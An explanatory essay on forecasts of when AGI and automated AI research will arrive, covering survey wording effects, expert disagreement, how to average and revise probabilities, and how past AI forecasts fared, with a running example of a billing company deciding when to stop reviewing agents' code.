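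Definitions matter more in comparisons with looser milestones. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His definition doesn't require AI to match the top 10% of people in those jobs, which could explain several of the years between his median and the panel's. 80,000 Hours criticises the Metaculus definition as too strict, because it requires robotic skills that AI doesn't need for office work, and too loose, because a model could satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

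In October 2026, the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicted "AGI 2027". This forecast is the hardest to compare with others because, as Lee points out, the report didn't define AGI.

### The same people, asked differently

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do all tasks better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave machines only a 20% chance of being able to do all occupations by 2079, and a 50% chance by 2116. The task and occupation forecasts can't both be right, because a machine that does every task better can also do every job.

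AI Impacts gave the two questions to randomly chosen groups of respondents, so different views about AI can't explain a gap of 69 years. The lead-up to the question probably explains some of it. Researchers who got the occupations question first estimated dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Having just thought about the hardest case, they would naturally give a later date. 80,000 Hours suggests that some respondents may have been thinking of jobs people will want humans to do, such as priest, or that respondents may not have thought carefully about the questions.

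The December 2024 survey contains a similar oddity. Todd reports that the median researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054, 12 years after the date for machines that do everything better than people. It seems unlikely that many respondents considered both questions together, though the answers aren't strictly contradictory, since hardly any people solve these problems either.

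Readers can also misunderstand what a panel has forecast. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported in 2025 that experts gave a 23% chance to very rapid progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. But the Forecasting Research Institute had asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality, and it later corrected the wording of its report. An answer of 23% is a probability of rapid progress if the expert thinks there is about a one in four chance that the whole panel will choose that scenario, but not if she is sure that about a quarter of the panel will.

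A survey's wording can change its median date by decades, so any single survey median deserves little weight. Wording can't explain why Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree, since they were answering the same question in the same conversation.

### When they answered, and who they are

Forecasts can also go out of date quickly. The survey date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and another five by December 2024. In April 2026, Eli Lifland's median for the automated coder was the middle of 2030. By November, his median for SAR, a harder milestone, was 2027. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, which he and his colleagues published in August, had shortened their timelines only slightly, so most of that change happened in under three months.

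The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered about six months before METR published its report on Anthropic. If the panel's experts have since moved their forecasts about three years earlier, as Lifland did on SAR, their median is still in the late 2040s. They might have moved further, but timing alone seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Not all forecasts have moved earlier. In the year to February 2026, Metaculus users moved their 25% and 50% dates later by two years each.

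Forecasting skill makes little difference on the panel's question. The panel's experts and superforecasters answered in the same weeks, and their medians are only three years apart. Interest in AI seems to matter more. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using the Metaculus definition. In 2023, Samotsvety, a group of especially successful forecasters who had studied AI in much more depth, gave about a 28% chance of the same event by 2030. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, which explains part of the difference. Samotsvety's members may also have learned from studying AI that progress was fast, or they may have chosen to study it because they already expected fast progress (self-selection). We can't tell from these data which explanation is right.

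The same problem affects AI companies, because people who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to work on it. Company leaders also benefit when investors believe their forecasts. In January 2025, Amodei expected AI broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, and OpenAI's Sam Altman expected AGI before the end of Trump's term. 80,000 Hours advises against dismissing such forecasts completely, because company leaders see the next models before anyone else.

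Incentives don't explain the differences between the forecasts in the table very well, though. Erdil works for Google DeepMind and has a median of 2040 for full automation. Kokotajlo works for a non-profit that wants companies to slow down, and he expects the explosion next year. A non-profit that warns of danger also has reasons to favour early dates, and a well-known sceptic would be embarrassed to change his mind. But discounting everyone with something to gain would leave hardly anybody to listen to, so examining their arguments is usually more useful.

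### What they still disagree about

Asking both sides of a disagreement what they would expect if some fact were settled can help find its source. In a small pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters what would happen in several hypothetical scenarios where AI research speeds up. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from different answers to four questions of this kind.

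#### Whether skill on verifiable tasks carries over to judgment

Patel argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that AI progress in one area carries over to others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at generating text and images too. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and the same methods now help in many other fields. Patel also thinks AI research has many measurable goals, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. AI could therefore become very good at AI research without first learning to, say, edit video well. It would then develop more general systems that could edit video.

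Cindy Wu, one of the critics he answers, says this skips the hard part, which is turning a vague aim into a measure that a model can't improve by cheating, and then finding the data and training problems to go with it. Patel replies that better data has contributed more to one stage of training than better model designs have. In a study he helped to fund, most of the improvement in public datasets between 2019 and 2026 came from better filtering and better artificial data, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. His reply works well for data used to predict text, but less well for the judgment needed to decide whether a discount in the billing code is a bug or a promise.

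METR's test-design task could help settle whether skill at checkable problems carries over to other work. If companies keep training mainly on checkable problems and METR's staff begin using evaluations that models designed, skill is carrying over. It mostly isn't if the designs are still only borderline when horizons on verifiable tasks reach a year. Video games would be a poor test because Erdil and Patel both expect AI to be able to beat any game on the Steam store next year, even though Erdil is far more sceptical about rapid change.

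#### Whether feedback compounds

Erdil says his main disagreement with Kokotajlo and Christiano is over how much better software alone could speed up AI progress. On the fast view, it could fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. The best evidence for this view is METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, which Christiano notes already includes the effects of diminishing returns and limited computing power. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that a large acceleration would probably follow.

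The argument against is that nobody has seen this feedback sustain itself without more chips and people. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to justify a high probability, though he doesn't claim to know that the feedback will die out. Alexander, whose median lies between theirs, calls this one of the biggest gaps in his understanding, because nobody knows what happens when there is far more AI talent than computing power.

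Benaich's report includes a prediction for 2027 that an autonomous team of AI systems will beat human-led research on models when both have the same time and computing power. Lee warns that this will be hard to score, because someone has to decide what counts as winning. Even a clear win would show only that AI can do the research. To find out whether the gains compound, a company would have to give its AI researchers a fixed set of chips for a year and record how long each doubling of efficiency took. The doublings should get shorter if Kokotajlo is right, while Erdil's caution would look right if they got longer.

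#### How fast institutions adapt

How quickly people adopt AI that can already do the work matters most for estimating when supervision will end. Alexander gives a 25% chance that less than three years will pass between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them, and a 50% chance that less than ten years will. Personal computers took about 20 years to reach most of the jobs where they were useful, but AI has so far spread faster, and AI companies' revenue has grown faster too. Very capable AI could also help with its own adoption, for example by learning a company's systems and training its staff.

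Several experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected this to be slow. Gizmodo quotes one who thought that radical change in major systems takes longer than four or five years. Another expected thousands of bottlenecks that nobody can see until everything around them has sped up. For example, a company that can write software in a day may find that its customers need three months to approve a new version. This argument is hard to refute in advance because nobody has identified the bottlenecks yet, but it fits the history of radiology and driverless cars.

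How long companies keep reviewing an agent's work after it passes their own tests would be better evidence of which side is right than total spending on AI, because a company can spend a lot on agents and still read everything they produce. If new companies built around agents take customers from those that kept their reviewers, the older companies will probably adapt within a few years. If insurers and customers insist on a human signature, reviews could easily continue for more than ten years after agents pass the tests.

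#### Whether current methods suffice

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, argues that systems trained mainly to predict text don't understand the physical world well enough to plan in it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that they fail unpredictably on cases unlike their training data, and wants to combine them with explicit symbolic reasoning. Neither argument directly implies a date, since researchers could find a missing idea in two years or in thirty. Patel has also argued for some time that models are less productive than they could be because they don't learn on the job as people do.

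Those who disagree reply that people have pointed to missing ingredients before, and companies have kept improving their models anyway. Todd recalls that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made a forecast in 2025 of the progress in mathematics that followed, and that Marcus dismissed it as "pure fantasy". Amodei doubts that learning on the job is essential, because models can already learn a good deal from the information available to them while they work. Kokotajlo accepts that current models learn inefficiently, but expects automated researchers to fix this fairly quickly. His answer depends on feedback compounding, so anyone who doubts that has less reason to accept his answer.

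Benaich also predicts that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of practical work, without anyone replacing the underlying model. Lee thinks this will also be hard to score, because companies measure failures differently. But the billing company could test it by keeping one model for several months and counting faults in new kinds of changes. A human engineer normally improves a lot in that time. If agents don't, even as their benchmark scores rise, the critics are right that something important is missing.

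### Combining two forecasts

Suppose one expert gives an event a 60% chance and another gives it 10%. The plain average is 35%. The alternative is to average on the scale of odds, where odds are p/(1 − p). The odds are 1.5 for the first expert and 0.111 for the second, and their geometric mean is

√(1.5 × 0.111) = 0.408, which corresponds to 0.408/1.408 = 29%.

The plain average is right if the experts disagree about how the world works and each view is equally likely to be correct. For example, if feedback has a 50% chance of compounding, and the event is 60% likely if it does and 10% likely if it doesn't, the event's total probability is 35%. Plain averages also keep a forecast consistent across dates. If each expert's probabilities for 2027, 2028 and later add up to 100%, the averages do too. Geometric means generally don't, so the forecaster has to rescale them.

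The geometric mean of the odds makes sense when the experts are estimating the same thing from similar information and their errors are about the same size on a logarithmic scale. It gives more weight than a plain average to forecasts near 0% and 100%, which is useful if that confidence is justified but can badly distort the result if it isn't. For forecasts of 60% and 0.1%, the plain average is 30%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 4%. Hardly anyone has enough evidence about AI in the 2030s to justify a forecast of 0.1%.

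The plain average is better for most of the disagreement here, because people like Erdil and Kokotajlo differ about a mechanism. But when neither forecast is extreme, the choice matters much less than the example suggests. If Erdil's forecast is 20% and Kokotajlo's is 55%, the plain average is 38% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 36%.

Averaging the experts' forecasts also beats picking an expert at random. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, the experts who said 60% and 10% score 0.16 and 0.81, which averages 0.485, while their average forecast of 35% scores 0.4225. If it doesn't happen, the experts' scores average 0.185 and the 35% forecast scores 0.1225. The average forecast does better by 0.0625 either way. An outsider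 who could reliably identify the better expert should still follow that expert.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Several experts who agree should be more convincing than one only to the extent that they have different evidence. Suppose two experts each start with a 10% probability for an event and raise it to 60% after seeing evidence. Each expert's evidence multiplied the odds by 13.5, from 1/9 to 1.5. If they saw entirely separate evidence, someone who combines it should multiply the original odds by 13.5 twice, which gives a probability of 95%. If they read the same report, the probability is still 60%.

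The early forecasts of November 2026 are much closer to the second case. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest single reason for their change. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that Christiano had made two large updates in two months, one from AI's results in mathematics and computer science and the other from METR's findings. The mathematician Olle Häggström was already shortening his timelines when he heard that interview, and he wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that it had pushed him further. Treating these as three independent warnings would therefore count METR's report up to three times.

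The three forecasters' agreement is still some evidence that they are right. Christiano could have read METR's report and found it unconvincing, so his reaction is evidence about how good its reasoning is. His update from mathematics is also largely separate. But together the three should get much less than three times the weight of one forecaster.

A simple remedy is to average the forecasts within each group that shares evidence, then average across the groups. If five forecasters give 50% because of one report, and another gives 10% for unrelated reasons, averaging all six gives 43%. Treating the five as one gives 30%. The right answer is probably between the two, depending on how much the five have in common. The panel's experts share evidence too, since most of them read the same news and papers, so the size of the panel shouldn't count for too much either.

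Averaging the dates in the table would be worse than any of this, because they are for different milestones. The midpoint between SAR in 2027 and the panel's AGI in 2050 is around 2038, but that date isn't a forecast of either one. Adding another milestone would change the average even if no expert had changed their mind. It is better to choose one event and one date, work out how likely each expert's view makes the event by that date, and average those probabilities.

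### How confident an outsider can be

Experts are uncertain individually as well as disagreeing with each other. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that these two sources each accounted for roughly half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts. The variances add:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between experts.

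If the two terms are equal, the total variance is twice that of a typical expert's own forecast, so the standard deviation is √2, or about 1.4, times as large. If a typical expert's 80% range runs ten years either side of her median, then, as a rough guide, an outsider who can't tell which expert is right should use about fourteen. Their finding covers all the panel's questions rather than AGI dates alone, so 1.4 is only a rough estimate for AGI dates. But an outsider needs a good reason to use a narrower range than a typical expert's.

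Disagreement also limits how extreme an outsider's probability can reasonably be. For TED-AI or something like it before 2028, the AI Futures Project's range centres on 50%, and the panel's figures imply about 3%. Ignoring the possibility of a deliberate slowdown, someone who gives each view at least a 20% chance of being right should end up between 12% and 41%. A probability outside that range requires more than 80% confidence that one of the views is wrong, which few outsiders can justify.

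Disagreement also doesn't justify waiting until the experts agree. 80,000 Hours compares it to 30% of experts saying your aeroplane will explode and 70% saying it won't. It would be a mistake to board just because there was no consensus. But this reasoning doesn't justify treating the most alarming forecast as the most likely.

The disagreement matters less for the billing company's manager than it appears from the table. Most of these milestones cover all office work or all AI research, while she needs agents that can reliably maintain one system. Erdil's 2040 median for full automation is compatible with agents making ordinary billing changes without review by 2030. Even if she agreed with the panel rather than the AI Futures Project, she would have no reason to make her own estimate twenty years later. She would mainly have to reconsider how long the recent trend will last and how soon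 agents will learn to recognise which changes they should ask someone about.

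## How earlier forecasts fared and how far to revise

Every predicted date for human-level AI that has passed so far was too early. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, a book excerpt, recounts that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop expected ten men to make "a significant advance" on language, creativity and self-improving machines in two months. In 1958 two of the field's founders, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

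This list makes forecasters look worse than it should, because only early dates can have failed by now. If half the experts of 1965 had said 1985 and the other half 2060, a list of failures would include only the first group. A fairer test is to look at all the predictions people made. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the prediction was made. The experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts and those that had already failed.

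In other cases, progress came sooner than forecast. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at the board game Go. A program beat one of the world's best players 19 years later.

Over the past decade, surveyed AI researchers have moved their forecasts earlier. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the AI Impacts surveys, the median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in late 2024, which puts it in 2042. The old habit of always saying "in twenty years" would have moved the date one year later every year. An older poll by Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, gave even odds around 2040–2050, a range that includes 2042. It is too early to score either forecast.

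### Recent forecasts were mostly too slow

In October 2026 Todd scored his own recent forecasts and other people's. Several of the forecasts came from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which he joined in August 2025. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
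|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
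| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers) | 2026, with a human partner |

Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel on both benchmarks, but actual progress was faster still. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030. If Todd's figures are for the same problems, AI had nearly reached 60% five years early.

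The mathematics forecast was the furthest off. OpenAI announced a solution to one Millennium Prize problem in September, but nobody has formally validated it. The evidence is better for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, certified the proof a day later.

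Strictly speaking, the milestone in the survey may not have been reached. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach and Claude then made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. A researcher who took the question to mean an AI working entirely alone could say that this hasn't happened yet. But it seems very unlikely that people whose median was 2054 expected anything like this in 2026. The 2023 survey had put the same milestone 27 years away, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. That is about 2050, so the researchers' date moved a few years later while AI was improving quickly.

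The institute's panel did better, but its question was easier because it also counted substantial help from AI. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, and AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* gives 20% by 2030. At a constant hazard, 20% by 2030 implies only about a 5% chance by November 2026. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving 81% or more by 2040 and another quarter giving 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

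A strong general record didn't protect forecasters from this error. In 2022 the institute ran a tournament with 169 superforecasters and subject experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of 2025, and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall. On AI, though, both had expected too little. Models beat their forecasts on tests of contest mathematics, exam knowledge and reading, and the superforecasters had underestimated progress most, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

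Respondents to one survey predicted benchmark scores roughly correctly. The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored their forecasts a year later. Most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were 7 points too high on a coding benchmark, 13 too low on a test of computer use, and 20 too low on a test of hacking skill.

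They did worse outside the benchmarks. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also gave 60%, 30% and 65% to OpenAI raising its official risk ratings for hacking, for biological and similar weapons, and for autonomy. All three happened, so their average squared error was 0.26. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25. (Three questions are far too few to say that they have no skill at this.)

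Todd gives two reasons for his own misses. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often chose a forecast between the fast trend and the slow one, but the fast trend continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, adding 2 percentage points every six months would bring it to 10% two years after the start, while doubling every six months would bring it to 32%.

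The survey of AI researchers probably underrepresents the people who see new models first, because it draws its respondents from conferences where AI companies now publish less. Its answers were also more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Company leaders were the main group to err in the other direction, by predicting progress too early. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to eighteen months. In March 2025, Dario Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, Anthropic put Claude's share of its own merged code at just over 80%, and few companies use AI as heavily. The executives who promised driverless cars were wrong by much more than a factor of three, the top of Todd's range.

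Todd agreed with most forecasters that AI wouldn't change GDP or employment much in this period, and so far it hasn't. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, thinks those who predicted rapid improvement in AI were clearly right, which makes the lack of disruption more puzzling to him. Epoch AI quotes a similar remark by Dwarkesh Patel, that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect, but useful as slowly as people with long timelines expect. AI revenue is an exception, since customers are presumably paying for something useful, and even AI Digest's bullish respondents underestimated it by half.

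Marcus was much harsher in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (March 2026), where he approvingly quotes another writer's claim that the predictions of people worried about AI have been wrong "nearly without exception". No company has built AGI, so anyone who promised it by 2025 was wrong. But most well-known forecasts of early AGI name dates that haven't passed, and where progress can be measured, the people who expected the most have been more accurate.

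The accuracy of *AI 2027* depends on what is measured. Todd reports that the AI Futures Project's own August 2026 update found events had moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. In April 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarised the scenario as AI passing the human level in mid-2027. Stretching those 27 months to match the slower pace gives a date between October 2027 and mid-2028. The scenario underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. It predicted much faster progress on OpenAI's real research tasks than occurred, which Naam attributes to forecasters' lack of real-world data rather than carelessness.

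The scenario received attention partly because Daniel Kokotajlo had forecast well before. In 2021 he published a history of the next five years, which Astral Codex Ten, looking back from 2025, calls "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable". He predicted that US limits on chip exports to China would come about a year and a half later than they did, and he predicted a wave of AI propaganda that never came. His success is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Scott Alexander, who wrote the review, also worked on *AI 2027*, and because many people guessed at AI's future in 2021 and whoever turned out to be right would have been remembered.

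### What a string of misses proves

Todd's table contains six forecasts that were too slow, but they are weaker evidence of bias than six independent errors would be. If the forecasts were independent and each was equally likely to be too fast or too slow, all six would be too slow one time in 64. Epoch AI notes, however, that scores on AI Digest's five benchmarks rise together, perhaps because they all reflect the same underlying ability. A forecaster who underestimates that ability will be too slow on all five.

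If the errors on n questions have an average correlation of ρ with each other, they carry as much information about the forecaster's bias as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent questions. With ρ at 0.7, ten benchmarks are worth about 1.4 independent tests. A hundred are still worth only about 1.4, because the figure can never exceed 1/ρ. Nobody has measured this correlation for AI forecasts, but it is probably high, since one fact (that the faster trend of 2024 continued) explains most of the misses.

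Past benchmark forecasts also do little to show whose long-run view is right. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast faster benchmark progress than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI points out that people can agree on next year's scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree in this way, so a year of fast benchmark progress shouldn't move anyone much from one view to the other.

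None of the forecasts in the table is about whether people stop checking AI's work. The closest is the share of work tasks done with AI's help, which includes tasks where an engineer reads every line of an agent's code. AI Digest's question about public opinion came closer to measuring trust, but there the forecast erred in the opposite direction. Respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. The respondents with the largest errors had expected a surge of worry about jobs and safety.

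### How far to correct for past slowness

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a median of ten years, and on past questions AI progressed twice as fast as she expected. Ignoring this would be a mistake. But halving all her dates would treat a few related misses as precise knowledge of her bias. A compromise is to raise the factor of 2 to a power w between 0 and 1, where

w = n / (n + k).

Here n is the effective number of independent tests, and k is the variance from luck in a single test divided by the variance from lasting differences between forecasters. If the two variances are equal, k is 1, so with n at 1.4, w is 0.58 and the correction is 2^0.58, or about 1.5. Her median falls from ten years to a little under seven, and with a constant hazard her chance of AGI within five years rises from 29% to about 40%. That increase is substantial, but only about half of what she would get by halving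 every date.

She may not need to revise her forecast further if she has already made this correction. Todd says he had fixed both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. The earlier estimate for the billing company's ordinary changes used a doubling time of 3.6 months, from the latest data, so speeding up that estimate again would adjust for the same surprise twice.

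The correction should also apply only to the part of a forecast where the error occurred. If the billing company's manager expects six years until agents are reliable enough and four more until the company trusts them, a factor of 1.5 shortens the six years to four and the total from ten years to eight. Applying the factor to all ten years would assume that insurers and managers have also been moving faster than people expected, and nothing in the benchmark record shows that. Naam's comparison with real work suggests that anyone who treats a benchmark horizon as the length of job an agent can do at the office should lengthen their forecast instead.

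### How the authors of *AI 2027* moved their dates

The AI Futures Project has publicly changed its forecast dates several times, so it is a good case for studying how much forecasters should revise their estimates.

| Published | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Fully autonomous coding | 2027, as the single most likely year |
| April 2025 | Superintelligence | Early 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | May 2031 |
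| December 2025 | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Middle of 2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo), about 2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

The December dates come from 一色's Japanese article *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, which describes them as a delay of about four years. It says that the new forecasting model, unlike the old one, included shortages of electricity, chips and data centres. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) both presented the change as a retreat.

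The team's views had changed less than these headlines suggest. The 2027 date was the most likely year, or mode, while the December dates were typical outcomes of a model that allowed for long delays. Such outcomes come later than the mode even if nobody changes their mind. Kokotajlo said at the time that the team's timelines had already been longer than 2027 when they published the scenario, and were now "a bit longer still".

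The dates then moved earlier in April 2026, slightly earlier again in August, and much earlier in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues were right to publish that their model had given such a large speedup a less than 4% chance, because it lets readers see that the model was either unlucky or wrong.

Zvi agreed with the direction of the change but wrote, "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago." He asked what people had expected the report to find, and whether they had really needed METR's staff to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace. He also worried that some people were now overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

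### How far one report should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the size of a revision. Convert the probability to odds, multiply by how many times likelier the evidence is if the event is coming than if it isn't, and convert back. For a prior of 20% and evidence that is six times likelier if the event is coming,

odds = 0.2/0.8 × 6 = 1.5, so the new probability is 1.5/2.5 = 60%.

Lifland revised his forecast by about this much in November. Assuming a constant hazard, his August median of about 2030 implies roughly a 20% chance of SAR by the end of 2027. If "likely" means about 60%, his new evidence had to be about six times as probable if SAR arrives by then as if it doesn't.

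METR's report alone probably doesn't justify a factor of six. Suppose METR would publish something like it 65% of the time if SAR were a year away. A factor of six would require METR to publish such a report only 11% of the time if SAR were further off. But METR gave a wide range for the speedup and partly guessed at AI's share of it, so it could easily publish a report like this when AI was contributing much less. If the figure is 16%, the factor is about four and the new probability is 50%. The model's 4% can't settle which figure is right, because it is the chance of a true speedup that large, not the chance that METR would estimate one. Lifland and colleagues had other evidence as well, so 60% is defensible, if a little high.

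Bayes' rule also turns Zvi's complaint into something that can be checked. Before a report comes out, a forecaster's probability should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a report will move her either to 60% or to 10%. If she thinks the two are equally likely, she should already be at 35%. Starting from 20% makes sense only if she gives the alarming report a one in five chance:

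0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%.

The charge is fair if a well-informed person in October should have given a finding like METR's more than a one-in-five chance. One in five does look low, because Anthropic had already published a speedup of 1.7 times and said that Claude was leading a quarter of its research. But METR's own team, who knew more about measuring acceleration than almost anyone, hadn't expected to find much.

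### A test for over- and under-reaction

A run of revisions contains more information than a single one. Suppose a forecaster starts at probability p and keeps revising until the event either happens (100%) or can no longer happen (0%). If she is calibrated and uses what she knows, then on average

sum of (each change in probability)² = p × (1 − p).

This holds because nobody can predict the direction of a calibrated forecaster's next revision from what she already knows. Her revisions are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the variance of the outcome, p × (1 − p). The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned this into a test of whether people revise too much or too little.

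For a forecaster who starts at 20%, the expected total of squared revisions is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A single jump from 20% to 60% contributes 0.4² = 0.16, which already equals that total. From 60%, she should expect another 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 before the question is settled.

This doesn't prove that she overreacted, because large jumps are fine if they are rare enough. The 0.16 is an average over everything that might have happened, including the 80% chance that the report is dull and she drops from 20% to 10%. That revision contributes only 0.01. The report's average contribution is 0.2 × 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.04, which leaves 0.12 for later news.

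The test becomes useful over many questions. On forty questions that all start at 20%, squared revisions should total about 6.4, counting the final step to 0% or 100%. A total of 10 would suggest that the forecaster overreacts to news that doesn't last, and a total of 3 that she moves slowly towards answers she could have reached sooner. Going from 20% to 100% in eight equal steps adds only 0.08 to the total, while a single step adds 0.64. A forecaster can pass the test without being well informed. Someone who says 20% on every question until the outcome is known will pass if one event in five happens.

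Repeated revisions in the same direction are another sign of under-reaction. The last three AI Futures revisions all moved its dates earlier, which supports Zvi's view. But the first of the three reversed the December 2025 revision, which had moved the dates later, and a reversal is a sign of over-reaction. Three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time by chance, so this history is too short to establish either fault. The dates in surveys of AI researchers have also moved earlier three times in a row, though different people answered each time.

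Asking the same people the same question again is a better basis for the test. The Forecasting Research Institute first did this with its panel in spring 2026, when it asked again about AI's impact on society by 2040.

### Keeping a forecast

The billing company's manager can keep her own forecast in a spreadsheet. She should begin with a definition that a colleague could apply without asking her what she meant, such as "For three months in a row, more than half of our ordinary billing changes reach customers without any employee having read them." "Agents work unsupervised" is too vague. She should also write down whether the forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and whether a review by another AI system counts as reading (under this definition it doesn't).

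Next she writes probabilities for two dates. Suppose she puts 50% on the end of 2031 and 75% on the end of 2036.

Then she lists the evidence that would change her forecast, and by how much, before she sees it. For example, an audit of 400 changes might find, by the end of 2027, few enough faults to show that review is no longer worthwhile. Suppose she gives this a 60% chance if review is going to end by 2031 and a 20% chance if it isn't. A good audit would then raise her forecast from 50% to 75%, and a bad or missing one would lower it to 33%. The overall chance of a good audit is 40%, and 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 33% gives her original 50%, so her numbers are consistent. People often plan only for the good result and forget that its absence should lower their forecast. A new benchmark record probably shouldn't be on the list, because she already expects several a year.

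She can't wait until 2031 to learn whether she forecasts well, so she should add questions that resolve within months, such as what next quarter's fault rate will be or whether the insurer will accept unread changes. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, says in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that recording its 2025 forecasts in advance and comparing them with events was useful enough to repeat.

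When the questions resolve, she compares her average squared error with that of a simple method, such as assuming that last year's trend continues. If the simple method has the lower error, she should use it. She should count questions that share a cause as roughly one question, or a single year of unusually fast AI progress will look like a dozen separate mistakes. Twenty independent forecasts of 70% could easily produce 10 hits or 18 by luck alone, so the first year of scores will reveal only large errors.
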